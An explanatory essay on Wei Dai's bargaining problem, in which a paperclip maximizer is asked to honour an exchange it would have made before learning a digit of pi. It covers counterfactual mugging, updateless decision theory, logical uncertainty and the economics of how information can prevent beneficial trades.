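# Whether to honour a deal one would have made before knowing a mathematical fact

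## The staples-maximizer problem and the ideas it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Bargaining theory studies how agents with different aims should divide the gains from an agreement. Both fields apply when people agree on terms before they know something that matters. For example, two farmers who agree in spring to pool their crops each accept a possible loss in return for a possible gain. In autumn, the one with the better harvest would do better by breaking the agreement, but most people think that farmer should keep it. In this case the farmers did make a deal, and the weather could have gone either way. It is much less clear what to think when nobody made the deal and the unknown was a mathematical fact.

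The computer engineer Wei Dai posted a case of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of such puzzles.

### The problem as Dai stated it

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai (2012) asks the reader to imagine waking up as a paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only aim is to maximize the number of paperclips. Omega, the reliable predictor who sets up the situation in thought experiments of this kind, says it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found that it is odd. Omega has therefore made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and has given the paperclip maximizer control of it. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a different universe and given it to a staples maximizer.

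| Millionth digit of pi | Who receives control | Paperclips the universe could produce | Staples it could produce instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (the actual case) | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10^20 | 10^10 |

Either way, control goes to the agent whose favourite product that universe is worse at making, by a factor of ten billion.

The paperclip maximizer checks Omega's claim about pi with its internal calculator and gets the same answer. Then a staples maximizer turns up and demands control of the universe. It says that the paperclip maximizer, before it knew the digit, would have wanted to precommit to a deal (the exchange) under which whichever of them received control would give it to the other. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action one might not want to take when the time comes. The paperclip maximizer would have wanted the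 exchange because it turns a one-half probability of 10^10 paperclips into a one-half probability of 10^20.

Dai does not say whether the staples maximizer's demand is right, but points out that either answer has uncomfortable consequences. If the demand is right, it seems that agents should generally act as if they had precommitted to the deals they would have made if they did not know logical facts (truths fixed by mathematics or logic alone) that they do know. It is hard to see where that principle stops. Dai asks what deal one would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or without knowing that 1+1=2. If the demand is wrong, the paperclip maximizer may also have to turn down the exchange when it is offered beforehand, while the digit is still unknown and the exchange looks like a very good bet.

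Dai also had a more realistic case in mind, in which two people building an AI together negotiate over its goals before they know how powerful it will be.

### Expected value and unknown digits

A maximizer is an agent that chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it, and for the paperclip maximizer that number is the count of paperclips. When the agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the act's expected utility. In the same way, a ticket that pays $10 with probability one quarter has an expected value of $2.50. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that the two most influential schools both tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility.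 They calculate it differently. Evidential decision theory considers how strongly an act correlates with good outcomes, while causal decision theory considers what the act would bring about.

The staples maximizer's argument relies on a probability of one half for a statement about pi, which ordinary probability theory does not supply. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows why. Suppose it is true that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from any other, so "1+1=2" implies the claim about the digit. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner who obeys those laws perfectly must therefore be at least as sure of the claim about the digit as of 1+1=2, even without calculating anything.

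Nobody's beliefs are like that. Someone who has not worked out a logical fact, or cannot yet do so, has logical uncertainty about it, and it seems reasonable to describe that uncertainty with probabilities too. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner who can't quickly compute a distant digit of pi to give "it is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Similarly, the probability that the digit is odd is one half, since five of the ten digits are odd. A digit of pi can therefore stand in for a coin toss, and a logical fact used this way is called a logical coin.

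A simple bet shows why such probabilities are needed. One option pays 1 or 0 according to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that under standard theory, which assumes that agents know every relevant logical truth, the only advice is to calculate the digit, which is probably beyond any computer. The sensible choice is surely the 0.6, because an unpredictable binary digit is worth 0.5 on average. Their own theory supports this choice only over a long series of such bets, because a rational agent must learn to treat remote binary digits as even odds, if they are as unpredictable as they look, but need not do so on the first try.

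An important difference between Dai's digit and this one is that the paperclip maximizer can compute Dai's, and has done so by the time the staples maximizer speaks.

### Counterfactual mugging

An earlier, simpler version of the puzzle uses an ordinary coin. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) supposes that Omega, who is known to be honest, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails, which Omega can predict. You had not heard of the game before and will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect.

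Judged ex post, after the result is in, paying is a plain loss of $100. Judged ex ante, from the position of someone who has not yet seen the coin, always paying when asked is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

while always refusing is worth nothing. The particular sums are not important. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use $10 and $100, which makes paying worth $45 ex ante and leaves the conflict just as it was.

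A person warned before the toss could have dealt with the conflict by precommitting. In Nesov's example, you sign a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you do not pay. You would then willingly pay on tails, since refusing would cost ten times as much. The thought experiment starts after the toss, when it is too late to sign such a contract, so the question is whether you should pay without one.

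The $4,950 is the value of a policy, a rule for what the agent will do in each situation it might face. "Pay if asked" is a policy, and so is "refuse if asked". Valuing a policy requires probabilities for the situations. The ones used here, a half for heads and a half for tails, are the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with before it learns anything more. Under most theories of choice, an agent should update, which means revising those probabilities based on what it sees and then choosing by the revised ones. An agent that sees tails lowers the probability of heads to zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts in its calculation.

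An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that looks best from the prior and follows it whatever it learns later. It can still respond to what it sees, because a policy may prescribe one act on heads and another on tails, but it does not let the observation change the weights by which it judges the policy. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) introduced what is now called updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory pays Omega.

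The idea applies even without a supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a card game in which the only predictor is a person who reasons well. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties make it best for him to state what he really thinks. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. An updateless Alice therefore hides her low card, even though she would lose nothing by showing it once she has drawn it. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent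 to counterfactual mugging.

In February 2010 Dai amended the theory so that the agent picks its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent chooses between a red button and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice wiped in between, though it is told which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. An agent that settles each choice separately may press red because it expects to press red in the other round. If it compares whole policies, it sees that pressing green both times is best.

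One reason to want to be updateless is reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding. Suppose an agent that updates, and so refuses Omega on tails, could rewrite the way it makes decisions before the toss. It would do so, because by its own calculation becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950, so it is not reflectively consistent. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory that recommends switching to another one as in some sense inconsistent, and they point out that causal decision theory does this. An agent can want to change how it decides without wanting to change its goals. A paperclip maximizer will only try to build other paperclip maximizers, according to *Reflective stability*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, but it may still want its successor to pursue paperclips by a different method of choice.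 *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, compares the problem to repeatedly snoozing an alarm, where the person who set the alarm and the person who hears it want different things.

### From a coin to a digit of pi

In September 2009 Nesov replaced the coin with a logical coin. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid you $10,000, but only if you would pay the $100 in the even case. For someone who has not worked out the digit and thinks odd and even equally likely, the policy of paying is again worth $4,950.

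The arithmetic is the same, but it is harder to say what it describes. The coin could have landed heads before it was tossed, whereas the digit was always even and people were only ever uncertain about it because they didn't know it. The $10,000 depends on the digit being odd, which is mathematically impossible. Asking what would happen in that case requires a counterlogical, a supposition that a false mathematical statement is true, and there is no agreed way to reason from one. Nesov suggested that Omega could edit the agent's program so that its test of the digit gave the opposite result.

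Dai's problem keeps the logical coin and adds a second agent. In counterfactual mugging, Omega wants nothing for itself and pays out on a prediction, according to rules it has announced. In Dai's story, Omega builds a universe, hands it over and takes no further part. The paperclip maximizer would have received its 10^20 paperclips only if the staples maximizer had given up a universe of its own to provide them. Dai does not explicitly say that it would have. When a reader raised this in the discussion, another replied that it was implied, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm. Omega's terms in counterfactual mugging are also fixed, whereas two maximizers that did not know the digit could have negotiated, and a straight swap is only one of the deals they could have made.

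People disagreed from the start about how much these additions matter. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates Dai's post to 21 March 2012. A week later, Vladimir Slepnev wrote a follow-up, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), which treats the problem as seemingly equivalent to counterfactual mugging with some twists: the coin is logical, the agent will later be able to calculate it, and the agent has to settle on its way of deciding before then. Dai replied that the problems differ because a full statement of logical counterfactual mugging must specify how Omega works out what you would do in the impossible case, while in the bargaining problem a solution must also provide the staples maximizer's view of what you would do.

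Slepnev also introduced some of the vocabulary used in later discussion. The title asks whether an agent should be updateless about logical facts as well as observations, which is now called logical updatelessness. Such an agent would need a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements, including false ones, that it would always use to judge its policies. In September 2013, participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, took up the question again. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the problem they worked on as a variant of Dai's.

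Nesov, who had invented the coin version, changed sides more than once in the comments under Dai's post. He finally said he no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about it, and Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

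## What the exchange of control is worth before and after the digit is known

The staples maximizer appeals to a calculation that the paperclip maximizer would have made before it knew the digit. In Dai's original story, the paperclip maximizer has no time to make this calculation, because it hears the digit as soon as it wakes up. In the discussion under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai added a version in which Omega explains the rules without revealing the digit, and the paperclip maximizer doesn't yet have enough computing power to work it out.

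At that point odd and even look equally likely. Without the exchange, the number of paperclips that the paperclip maximizer can expect is

½ × 10^10 + ½ × 0 = 5 × 10^9.

With the exchange, which pays off only if the digit is even, the number is

½ × 0 + ½ × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19.

The exchange makes the paperclip maximizer's prospects ten billion times better. The staples maximizer's figures are the same, counted in staples.

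Once both know that the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer can expect 10^10 paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands control over. The staples maximizer can expect no staples in the first case and 10^20 in the second. When something is worth so much more to one party than to another, the first can usually offer enough in exchange to get it. Here the staples maximizer has nothing to offer, because this universe can yield at most 10^10 paperclips and the paperclip maximizer can get all of them by refusing.

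### Other odds, and doubts about the calculator

The exchange doesn't depend on the odds being even. Let p be the probability that the digit is odd. The paperclip maximizer expects p × 10^10 paperclips without the exchange and (1−p) × 10^20 with it, so it gains if

(1−p) × 10^20 > p × 10^10.

This holds unless p is within about 10^-10 of 1. The staples maximizer's condition is p × 10^20 > (1−p) × 10^10, which holds unless p is within about 10^-10 of 0. Between those limits both want the exchange, so even an agent that was 99.9999% sure it was about to receive control would still want to sign.

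If the same formula applied to a calculator that might be faulty, even a slight doubt would seem to give the paperclip maximizer reason to hand over the universe. Suppose it already has control and thinks there is one chance in a million that the digit is really even. Then (1−p) × 10^20 comes to 10^14, ten thousand times more than the 10^10 paperclips it can make by refusing.

This is a mistake, because the formula only describes the position before Omega assigns control. The 10^20 paperclips in it come from a universe that Omega would build if the digit were even and that the staples maximizer would then give away. A paperclip maximizer that already has control controls a different universe, which can produce 10^10 paperclips. Even if Omega and the calculator both got the digit wrong, it still has that universe, and handing it over produces staples. The expected number of paperclips from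 handing it over is therefore zero, however unreliable the calculator is.

Commenters on Dai's post pointed out that the staples maximizer only asks for the universe if the digit is odd, so anyone who trusts Omega can infer the digit from being asked, without the calculator. The exchange therefore stops being attractive to both sides when Omega assigns control, even if nobody computes the digit.

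### If each extra paperclip matters less

A strict maximizer wants the second billion paperclips just as much as the first. People are rarely like that about anything, and Dai's figures are so large that it makes a big difference. Suppose instead that utility grows as the logarithm of output, so that every tenfold increase adds one unit. Then 10^10 paperclips are worth 10 units and 10^20 are worth 20. (The logarithm of zero is undefined, so let an agent that gets nothing have 0 units, as if it had a single paperclip.)

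Under this rule, the paperclip maximizer expects 10p units without the exchange and 20(1−p) with it. It gains from the exchange only if p is below 2/3, and the staples maximizer gains only if p is above 1/3. The table shows how the results of the two rules differ at the same odds.

| Probability that the digit is odd | Expected paperclips without the exchange | Expected paperclips with it | Logarithmic units without it | Logarithmic units with it |
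|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^19 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 × 10^9 | 10^19 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.999999 | about 10^10 | 10^14 | about 10 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 10^10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At even odds the exchange now only doubles the paperclip maximizer's prospects, and at 90% it is a bad deal.

However, if agents like these can divide a universe's capacity, they would do better to share it equally, whichever universe Omega builds, than to swap. The paperclip maximizer then makes 5 × 10^9 paperclips if the digit is odd (9.7 units) and 5 × 10^19 if it is even (19.7 units). At even odds that averages 14.7 units, compared with 10 from the exchange, and both parties gain from sharing at any p between about 1.5% and 98.5%. The range of 1/3 to 2/3 therefore applies only to the swap, and agents that dislike risk could still agree to share well outside it. Strict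 maximizers would prefer the swap, because sharing halves their expected output.

One reader commenting on Dai's post noticed that they intuitively treated the value of paperclips as linear when the alternatives were physical possibilities, but as logarithmic when the uncertainty was about logic. They called this unjustified, and it is hard to see what could justify it, since how much an agent wants a given number of paperclips shouldn't depend on why it was unsure of getting them. But this habit may explain why some people find the exchange less attractive with a digit of pi than with a coin.

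### The exchange as a prisoner's dilemma

These figures all assume that both parties keep the agreement. Before either party knows the digit, each can choose a policy of either handing over control or keeping it if it gets it. At even odds, the four combinations of policies give these expected outputs.

| | Staples maximizer would hand over | Staples maximizer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximizer would hand over** | 5 × 10^19 paperclips; 5 × 10^19 staples | 0 paperclips; 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 staples |
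| **Paperclip maximizer would keep** | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 paperclips; 0 staples | 5 × 10^9 paperclips; 5 × 10^9 staples |

Whatever the other does, each party adds 5 × 10^9 to its own expected output by keeping control. But it also takes 5 × 10^19 away from the other, so both do far worse if both keep control than if both hand it over. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which handing over control is cooperating and keeping it is defecting. The gain from defecting is tiny compared with the harm to the other party. With logarithmic utility, the gain is much larger relative to the harm. The paperclip maximizer then gets 15 units for defecting against a cooperator, 10 if both cooperate, 5 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone.

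Nesov described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in the discussion under Dai's post, and added that the players could also bargain over mixed strategies, in which a player hands over control only with some probability. If the staples maximizer promises to hand over control for certain and the paperclip maximizer promises to do so only with probability q, the staples maximizer expects ½ × q × 10^20 staples instead of 5 × 10^9, so it gains as long as q is above 10^-10. The even exchange is the obvious deal because the two sides are in the same position, but both would prefer a very wide range of unequal deals to no deal.

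Once the players learn the digit, there is no longer a dilemma. Only the winner, the player that receives control, has a choice, and it is between 10^10 and nothing. The loser gets nothing unless the winner gives it something, and it cannot pressure the winner to do so.

Nesov at first saw no paradox in this. He reasoned that the 10^20 was only available to a loser, as a gift from a winner that didn't know it had won. An informed winner won't make the gift, so the prize disappears. He then withdrew this view because learning the fact seemed to lower everyone's expected utility whichever way the fact turned out, and he thought there ought to be some way to keep the 10^20 available.

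### Why the news seems to hurt both sides

Suppose Omega offers to announce the digit either before or after the two maximizers sign a binding agreement. If Omega announces it first, they will never sign, and the paperclip maximizer gets 10^10 paperclips if the digit is odd and none if it is even, an average of 5 × 10^9. If they sign first, the paperclip maximizer expects 5 × 10^19, which is more than it would get in either case after an early announcement.

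Free information can't leave an ordinary agent choosing alone worse off, because the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. It can here because the exchange needs the consent of two agents. The announcement doesn't change what the exchange is worth on average. The paperclip maximizer gets 0 from it if the digit is odd and 10^20 if it is even, which averages 5 × 10^19. But the announcement does change who will agree. If the digit is odd, only the staples maximizer will agree, and if it is even, only the paperclip maximizer will, so the exchange doesn't happen in either case. Whether that lost gain gives an informed paperclip maximizer any reason to comply is a separate question.

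Before the announcement, the exchange only has to be worth more to the paperclip maximizer on average than no exchange, and it is. After the announcement, the exchange has to be acceptable given the particular digit, and it fails if the digit is odd. *Relational Communication* (2019), an economics paper on ongoing relationships, credits Bergemann and Morris with showing the general point that more information can add to the incentive constraints an agent faces, and so reduce the set of outcomes possible in equilibrium.

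Hirshleifer described this effect in economics in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In his example, people trade claims to corn before they know which of two states the world will be in. Some own more corn in one state and some in the other, so if they are risk-averse, they can insure each other by trading claims. But if someone announces the state before the market opens, claims to corn in the other state become worthless, and people who own mostly those claims have little to sell. Hirshleifer concluded that, since nobody knows in advance who would be unlucky, the community would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until everyone had traded, after which the announcement would do no harm.

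Hirshleifer also distinguished two kinds of information. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually learn, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding out something that is already true but will stay hidden unless someone looks. One of his examples of discovery was the millionth digit of pi.

Hirshleifer thought the analysis was essentially the same for both kinds of information, with one adjustment. With a discovery, the relevant probability is that the fact is true and somebody finds it out in time, which is generally lower than the probability that it is true. He therefore saw no obstacle to putting ordinary probabilities on a fact already settled. But the people in his analysis trade before they learn the fact, so nobody has to ask what would have happened if it had been false.

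Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of how such a deal works as insurance. One person will have 100 units of resources in one state and 25 in the other, and a second person will have the reverse. The states are equally likely, and each person's utility is the square root of their resources. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to pool everything and split it equally, each is sure to get 62.5 units, for a utility of about 7.9. If they learn the state first, the person with 100 units already has a utility of 10 and would gain nothing by sharing, so there is no deal.

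Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, although Drèze was the first to see that information could have negative value in this way, according to *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005). The paper also mentions a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed turned down a free genetic test. One of the reasons they gave was that they might lose their health insurance, which is the same kind of worry, since a result can make it impossible to insure against what it reveals.

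The damage can extend to everyone. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, showed that better information makes every person worse off in a competitive market if the economy as a whole behaves like a single agent that owns all its wealth. (The loss is in what each person can expect beforehand. Someone who turns out to be lucky is glad that the news came early.)

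The two maximizers trade at the same point as Hirshleifer's traders, but for a different reason. His traders want insurance, whereas a strict paperclip maximizer doesn't care about risk. The exchange even gives it a bigger gamble, between nothing and 10^20 instead of between nothing and 10^10. It gains because control is worth ten billion times more to it in one state than in the other, and the reverse is true for the staples maximizer.

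Forethought also gives an example of this kind of trade. Ava and Ben each hold 50 units of resources in a state with a 10% chance and 50 in a state with a 90% chance. Both are risk-neutral. Ava values each unit a hundred times more in the unlikely state, while Ben values units equally in both states. Ben sells Ava all his units in the unlikely state for 6 of hers in the likely one. Ava's expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4. As with insurance, they have to trade before they learn which state they are in. In a separate model of two great powers dividing future resources, the gains from a deal likewise shrink as it becomes clearer who would win without one.

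Information is often useful too, which may make up for the loss. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, set the Hirshleifer effect against what they call the Blackwell effect, the improvement in people's decisions when they know more. Hirshleifer had already given an example in which traders can also invest some of their corn now to get more later. An announcement lets them choose the better investment, and this benefit has to be weighed against the lost insurance. Which effect is larger depends on the case. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a model in which people have no insurance contracts. Public information helps them protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder to share risk through the market, and under some conditions they would be better off without it even if it were free and precise.

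In Dai's problem, the only effect of learning the digit early is to prevent the exchange. Knowing the digit early doesn't help anyone make more paperclips or staples, because whoever ends up with a universe can see what it is good for.

### When only one side knows

So far either both parties have known the digit or neither has. Suppose the paperclip maximizer secretly works it out before Omega assigns control, while the staples maximizer believes that they are both still ignorant. The paperclip maximizer will accept the exchange if the digit is even and find some excuse to refuse if it is odd. Judged before it does the calculation, this plan is worth

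½ × 10^10 + ½ × 10^20 = 5 × 10^9 + 5 × 10^19

paperclips. The staples maximizer gets nothing in either case. These are exactly the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator, although the paperclip maximizer never breaks a promise.

The exchange fails if one party knows the digit and the other is aware of this. If the paperclip maximizer knows the digit, it will agree only when the digit is even, which is when the staples maximizer would give up control and get nothing back. A staples maximizer that knows the other side is informed will therefore refuse, and both are back to 5 × 10^9.

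This makes secret calculation a very poor bet for a strict maximizer. If it succeeds, it adds only 5 × 10^9 to the 5 × 10^19 it could expect from an honest exchange, and if it is discovered, it loses almost all of the 5 × 10^19. It should therefore calculate the digit only if the chance of discovery is below about one in ten billion. With logarithmic utility, the temptation is much stronger. Success is worth 15 units, discovery 5 and an honest exchange 10, so secret calculation is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is less than one half.

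Hirshleifer found a much larger private reward for secret knowledge. In his example, everyone owns 80 units of corn payable in one state and 200 payable in the other. A trader who secretly learns that the second state will occur can sell the 80 worthless units at the old prices and buy another 133 that will pay. Nobody can do this once the information is public, because prices change immediately. The informed trader can profit only at other people's expense, and can do so because one trader in a large market is too small to affect the price. But in a two-party negotiation, the other side has good reason to wonder why the offer looks so good.

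Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, showed that a player who alone becomes better informed can't do worse at equilibrium when the informed and uninformed cases are both possibilities within a single larger game. He argued that knowledge appears to harm a player when we instead compare two separate games, one with the player informed and one without, in which the other players behave differently. Likewise, the paperclip maximizer is never worse off for learning the digit in secret. It loses when the staples maximizer changes its behaviour because it knows, or suspects, that the paperclip maximizer has learned the digit.

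An agent can therefore benefit if the other side believes that it may be ignorant. *The value of ignorance* analyses a contract in which one party, before signing, can privately investigate a fact that affects the payoffs. With two possible states, that party gains strategically because it may have stayed uninformed, and there is no equilibrium in which it is perfectly informed. A paperclip maximizer that wants the exchange has to leave the calculator off and convince the staples maximizer that it is off.

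## Whether a deal that was never made can bind

In Dai's story the two maximizers never made an agreement, so the staples maximizer can only appeal to one that the paperclip maximizer would have made. Slepnev argued that such an agreement may still be binding.

### The successor argument

Slepnev made the argument in a chat with Dai and then repeated it in the discussion under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* and in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* He used counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, a problem with only one agent besides Omega. In his version, an AI has to write a successor program that will face Omega in its place. The AI can't compute the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will have as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives the successor's winnings and bears its losses. The argument has six steps.

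1. An agent should always do what it would have precommitted to do.
2. Precommitting amounts to writing a successor that will act in a certain way.
3. All the AI has to decide about this successor is whether it pays the $100 if Omega asks.
4. That decision is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. An AI that thinks odd and even equally likely accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays.
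6. The AI should therefore also pay if it faces Omega itself, even if it can compute the digit by then.

Slepnev found the conclusion startling. To the successor, which can see that the digit is even, Omega's request looks like a demand for $100 because 2+2=4. But an AI that would write a successor that pays, and would itself refuse to pay in the same position, would want to replace the way it decides, so it isn't reflectively consistent.

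In Dai's problem, the AI decides whether its successor hands over control when asked. Under the bet, the AI gives up 10^10 paperclips if the digit is odd and gains 10^20 if it is even, assuming the staples maximizer would do its part.

Slepnev wondered whether the argument only showed that probabilities are a weird way to represent logical uncertainty. An AI could avoid the conclusion by refusing to bet on digits of pi, but it would then have no reason to prefer a guaranteed 0.6 to a gamble on a remote binary digit.

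If the AI does bet on digits, steps 2 to 5 are hard to fault, but they only show what an ignorant AI should build. Applying that conclusion to an informed AI requires step 1. Some readers of Slepnev's post doubted that step. One asked how anyone could be sure enough of it to build it into a decision theory. Another asked whether there was a proof that agents who follow it always do at least as well as agents who don't. A third pointed out that there can't be one without further conditions, because the universe might punish agents for precommitting. A defender replied that the principle seemed obviously true and much better than the alternatives, though tricky to formalize.

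*Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016) describes the same conflict within a single agent, one that always follows the policy it would have approved in advance but only considers worlds consistent with the theorems it has proved. Before it proves what the digit is, this agent favours paying Omega, and afterwards it favours refusing. Demski says that "dumb" agents don't want to become "smart" ones. Before the proof, the agent would pay up to $4,950 to have its later choice fixed.

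Demski is inclined to accept Slepnev's conclusion, because being updateless about logic gives the highest expected value from the uncertain agent's point of view. An informed agent can reply that it no longer has that point of view. Demski also recalls an argument from Scott Garrabrant that applies even to an informed agent. Omega may find out what you would do by simulating you and making the simulation believe that the digit calls for payment. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, even by checking the digit, because Omega could tamper with your reasoning too. If you are the simulation, you want to pay so that the real you gets $10,000.

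This gives an informed agent a reason to pay that doesn't require it to care about an impossible world, since the digit might really be odd. However, as Demski acknowledges, the argument depends on how Omega makes its prediction. In Dai's story Omega doesn't reward anyone for a predicted choice, so the argument would apply there only if the staples maximizer were running the simulation.

### Whether the successor has only one decision to make

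Nesov questioned step 3. A programmer who doesn't know a fact can still write a program that looks it up and acts accordingly, so the AI seems to have more choices than "pay" and "refuse". It could tell the successor to compute the digit and pay only if the digit has a certain value. Slepnev first replied that this defeated the argument, then edited the reply to say that it didn't.

A commenter called Tyrrell had noticed that being asked already reveals the digit, so the instruction "pay if asked and the digit is even" is the same as "pay if asked".

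Nesov then agreed that there was only one decision to make, but thought that the AI should decide against paying. Once Omega has asked for payment, the successor can infer that the digit is even, so paying loses $100. But when the AI writes the program, it doesn't know whether Omega will ask, so the instruction to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Both calculations are correct, and they value the same instruction from different positions. Tyrrell's point therefore saves step 3, but it doesn't show that an agent in the successor's position should accept the AI's valuation.

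### Nesov's objection and Dai's reply

Nesov's deeper objection begins with the ordinary coin. He saw counterfactual mugging as a coordination problem between two versions of you, one that sees heads and one that sees tails. They have the same aims and differ only in what they know about the coin. If each sets that knowledge aside, they will reason in the same way and arrive at the same policy. Each then looks at the coin again and takes the action the policy specifies for that result. Nobody has to precommit on this account, which Nesov saw as an advantage because precommitment requires someone to be around early enough and to plan for everything that might happen.

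Agents who coordinate in this way only need to set aside what they don't have in common. The paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer both know that the digit is odd, so Nesov argued that they can use this fact in choosing their policy and ignore the world where the digit is even. In the odd world, the paperclip maximizer has control and the staples maximizer has nothing to offer, so the paperclip maximizer should keep everything, whatever the two might have agreed before they knew the digit.

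The objection relies on a distinction between coins and digits. According to Nesov, when you see how a coin landed, you learn which of several worlds you are in, and the others still exist and matter equally, but when you work out a digit, you learn which worlds exist at all.

A reader of Slepnev's post doubted that this difference exists. Suppose a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and you can open it once you solve a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the solution. The reply was that a mathematical fact determines what every working calculator will display in every possible world, whereas a box might be full in some worlds and empty in others.

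That answer will satisfy someone who thinks that heads and tails both happen somewhere. Someone who thinks that the coin landed once and the other result never happened will probably see less difference between the coin and the digit. They could consistently pay in both cases or refuse in both, but they would need some other reason to pay in the coin case and refuse in the digit case.

Dai's reply to Nesov didn't address this distinction. He imagined an agent that planned to keep everything. While the agent was still ignorant and the exchange still looked attractive, Omega would offer to replace it with an AI that would later hand over control. Dai asked what the agent would do. He added that both versions of updateless decision theory he was considering led to handing over control, one by rewriting itself and the other without doing so. He asked which decision theory was right if this was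 wrong.

Nesov asked what an agent could achieve by rewriting itself if it could wait, compute the digit and decide then. He could see two uses for rewriting, since the agent might expect to be short of computing power later or might need to reassure others who couldn't follow its later reasoning. Dai answered that the agent would have plenty of computing power later. The offer was simply to become an AI that hands over control, and he asked how Nesov would justify turning it down.

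Nesov had no justification. He suggested that the problem might involve four agents, because there is also an impossible pair: a staples maximizer that has control because the digit is even, and a paperclip maximizer that doesn't. These two would know that they were impossible. Nesov compared them to a logical system that adds to the usual axioms of arithmetic the claim that those axioms are inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the claim is false, but reasoning within the system still never leads to a contradiction. He thought that agents that knew they were impossible might similarly be able to reason and take part in a joint decision.

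| Who coordinates | What they all know | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual pair | Omega's rules, the digit and who has control | The paperclip maximizer keeps control |
| The actual pair and the impossible pair | Omega's rules | Whoever has control hands it over |

The second row of the table doesn't depend on leverage, though Nesov went back for a time to the view that the loser's lack of leverage settles the matter. If the impossible pair counts, the paperclip maximizer hands over control because of what it gets in the impossible world, even though nobody in its own world can reward it. The dispute is therefore about whether an impossible world should count. Dai's reply shows that an ignorant agent has to count both possibilities, since it can't tell which is impossible, but not that the agent must keep counting both after it finds out.

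Slepnev tried to avoid impossible worlds. He argued that about half of all logical coins come up each way, so an agent that might meet Omega over any of many digits should always pay. With a thousand digits, it would pay $100 about 500 times and receive $10,000 about 500 times, for a profit of about $4.95 million in the real world. Slepnev conceded that this was cheating, because the thought experiment contains only one digit. Nesov agreed that the agent should cooperate if one can't separate the case from others like it, but thought the problem should then say so. For each digit on which Omega asks for payment, an agent that refuses does better than one that pays. Paying is better only if the agent has to choose a single policy for all the digits, but Dai's paperclip maximizer has only one universe to decide about.

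### Signed deals, missed chances and agents that were never ignorant

The staples maximizer refers to what the paperclip maximizer would have wanted "before you knew the millionth digit of pi". In at least three situations, someone might say this to an agent that now knows the digit.

If an agent signed a deal before knowing the mathematical fact, people generally think it has a reason to perform, even if nobody can force it to. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes something similar in people's dealings with themselves. A decision made today appears to have rational authority over what a person does later, though it doesn't physically force them to act, and they remain in rational control when they act on it. But this authority comes from a decision that someone actually made.

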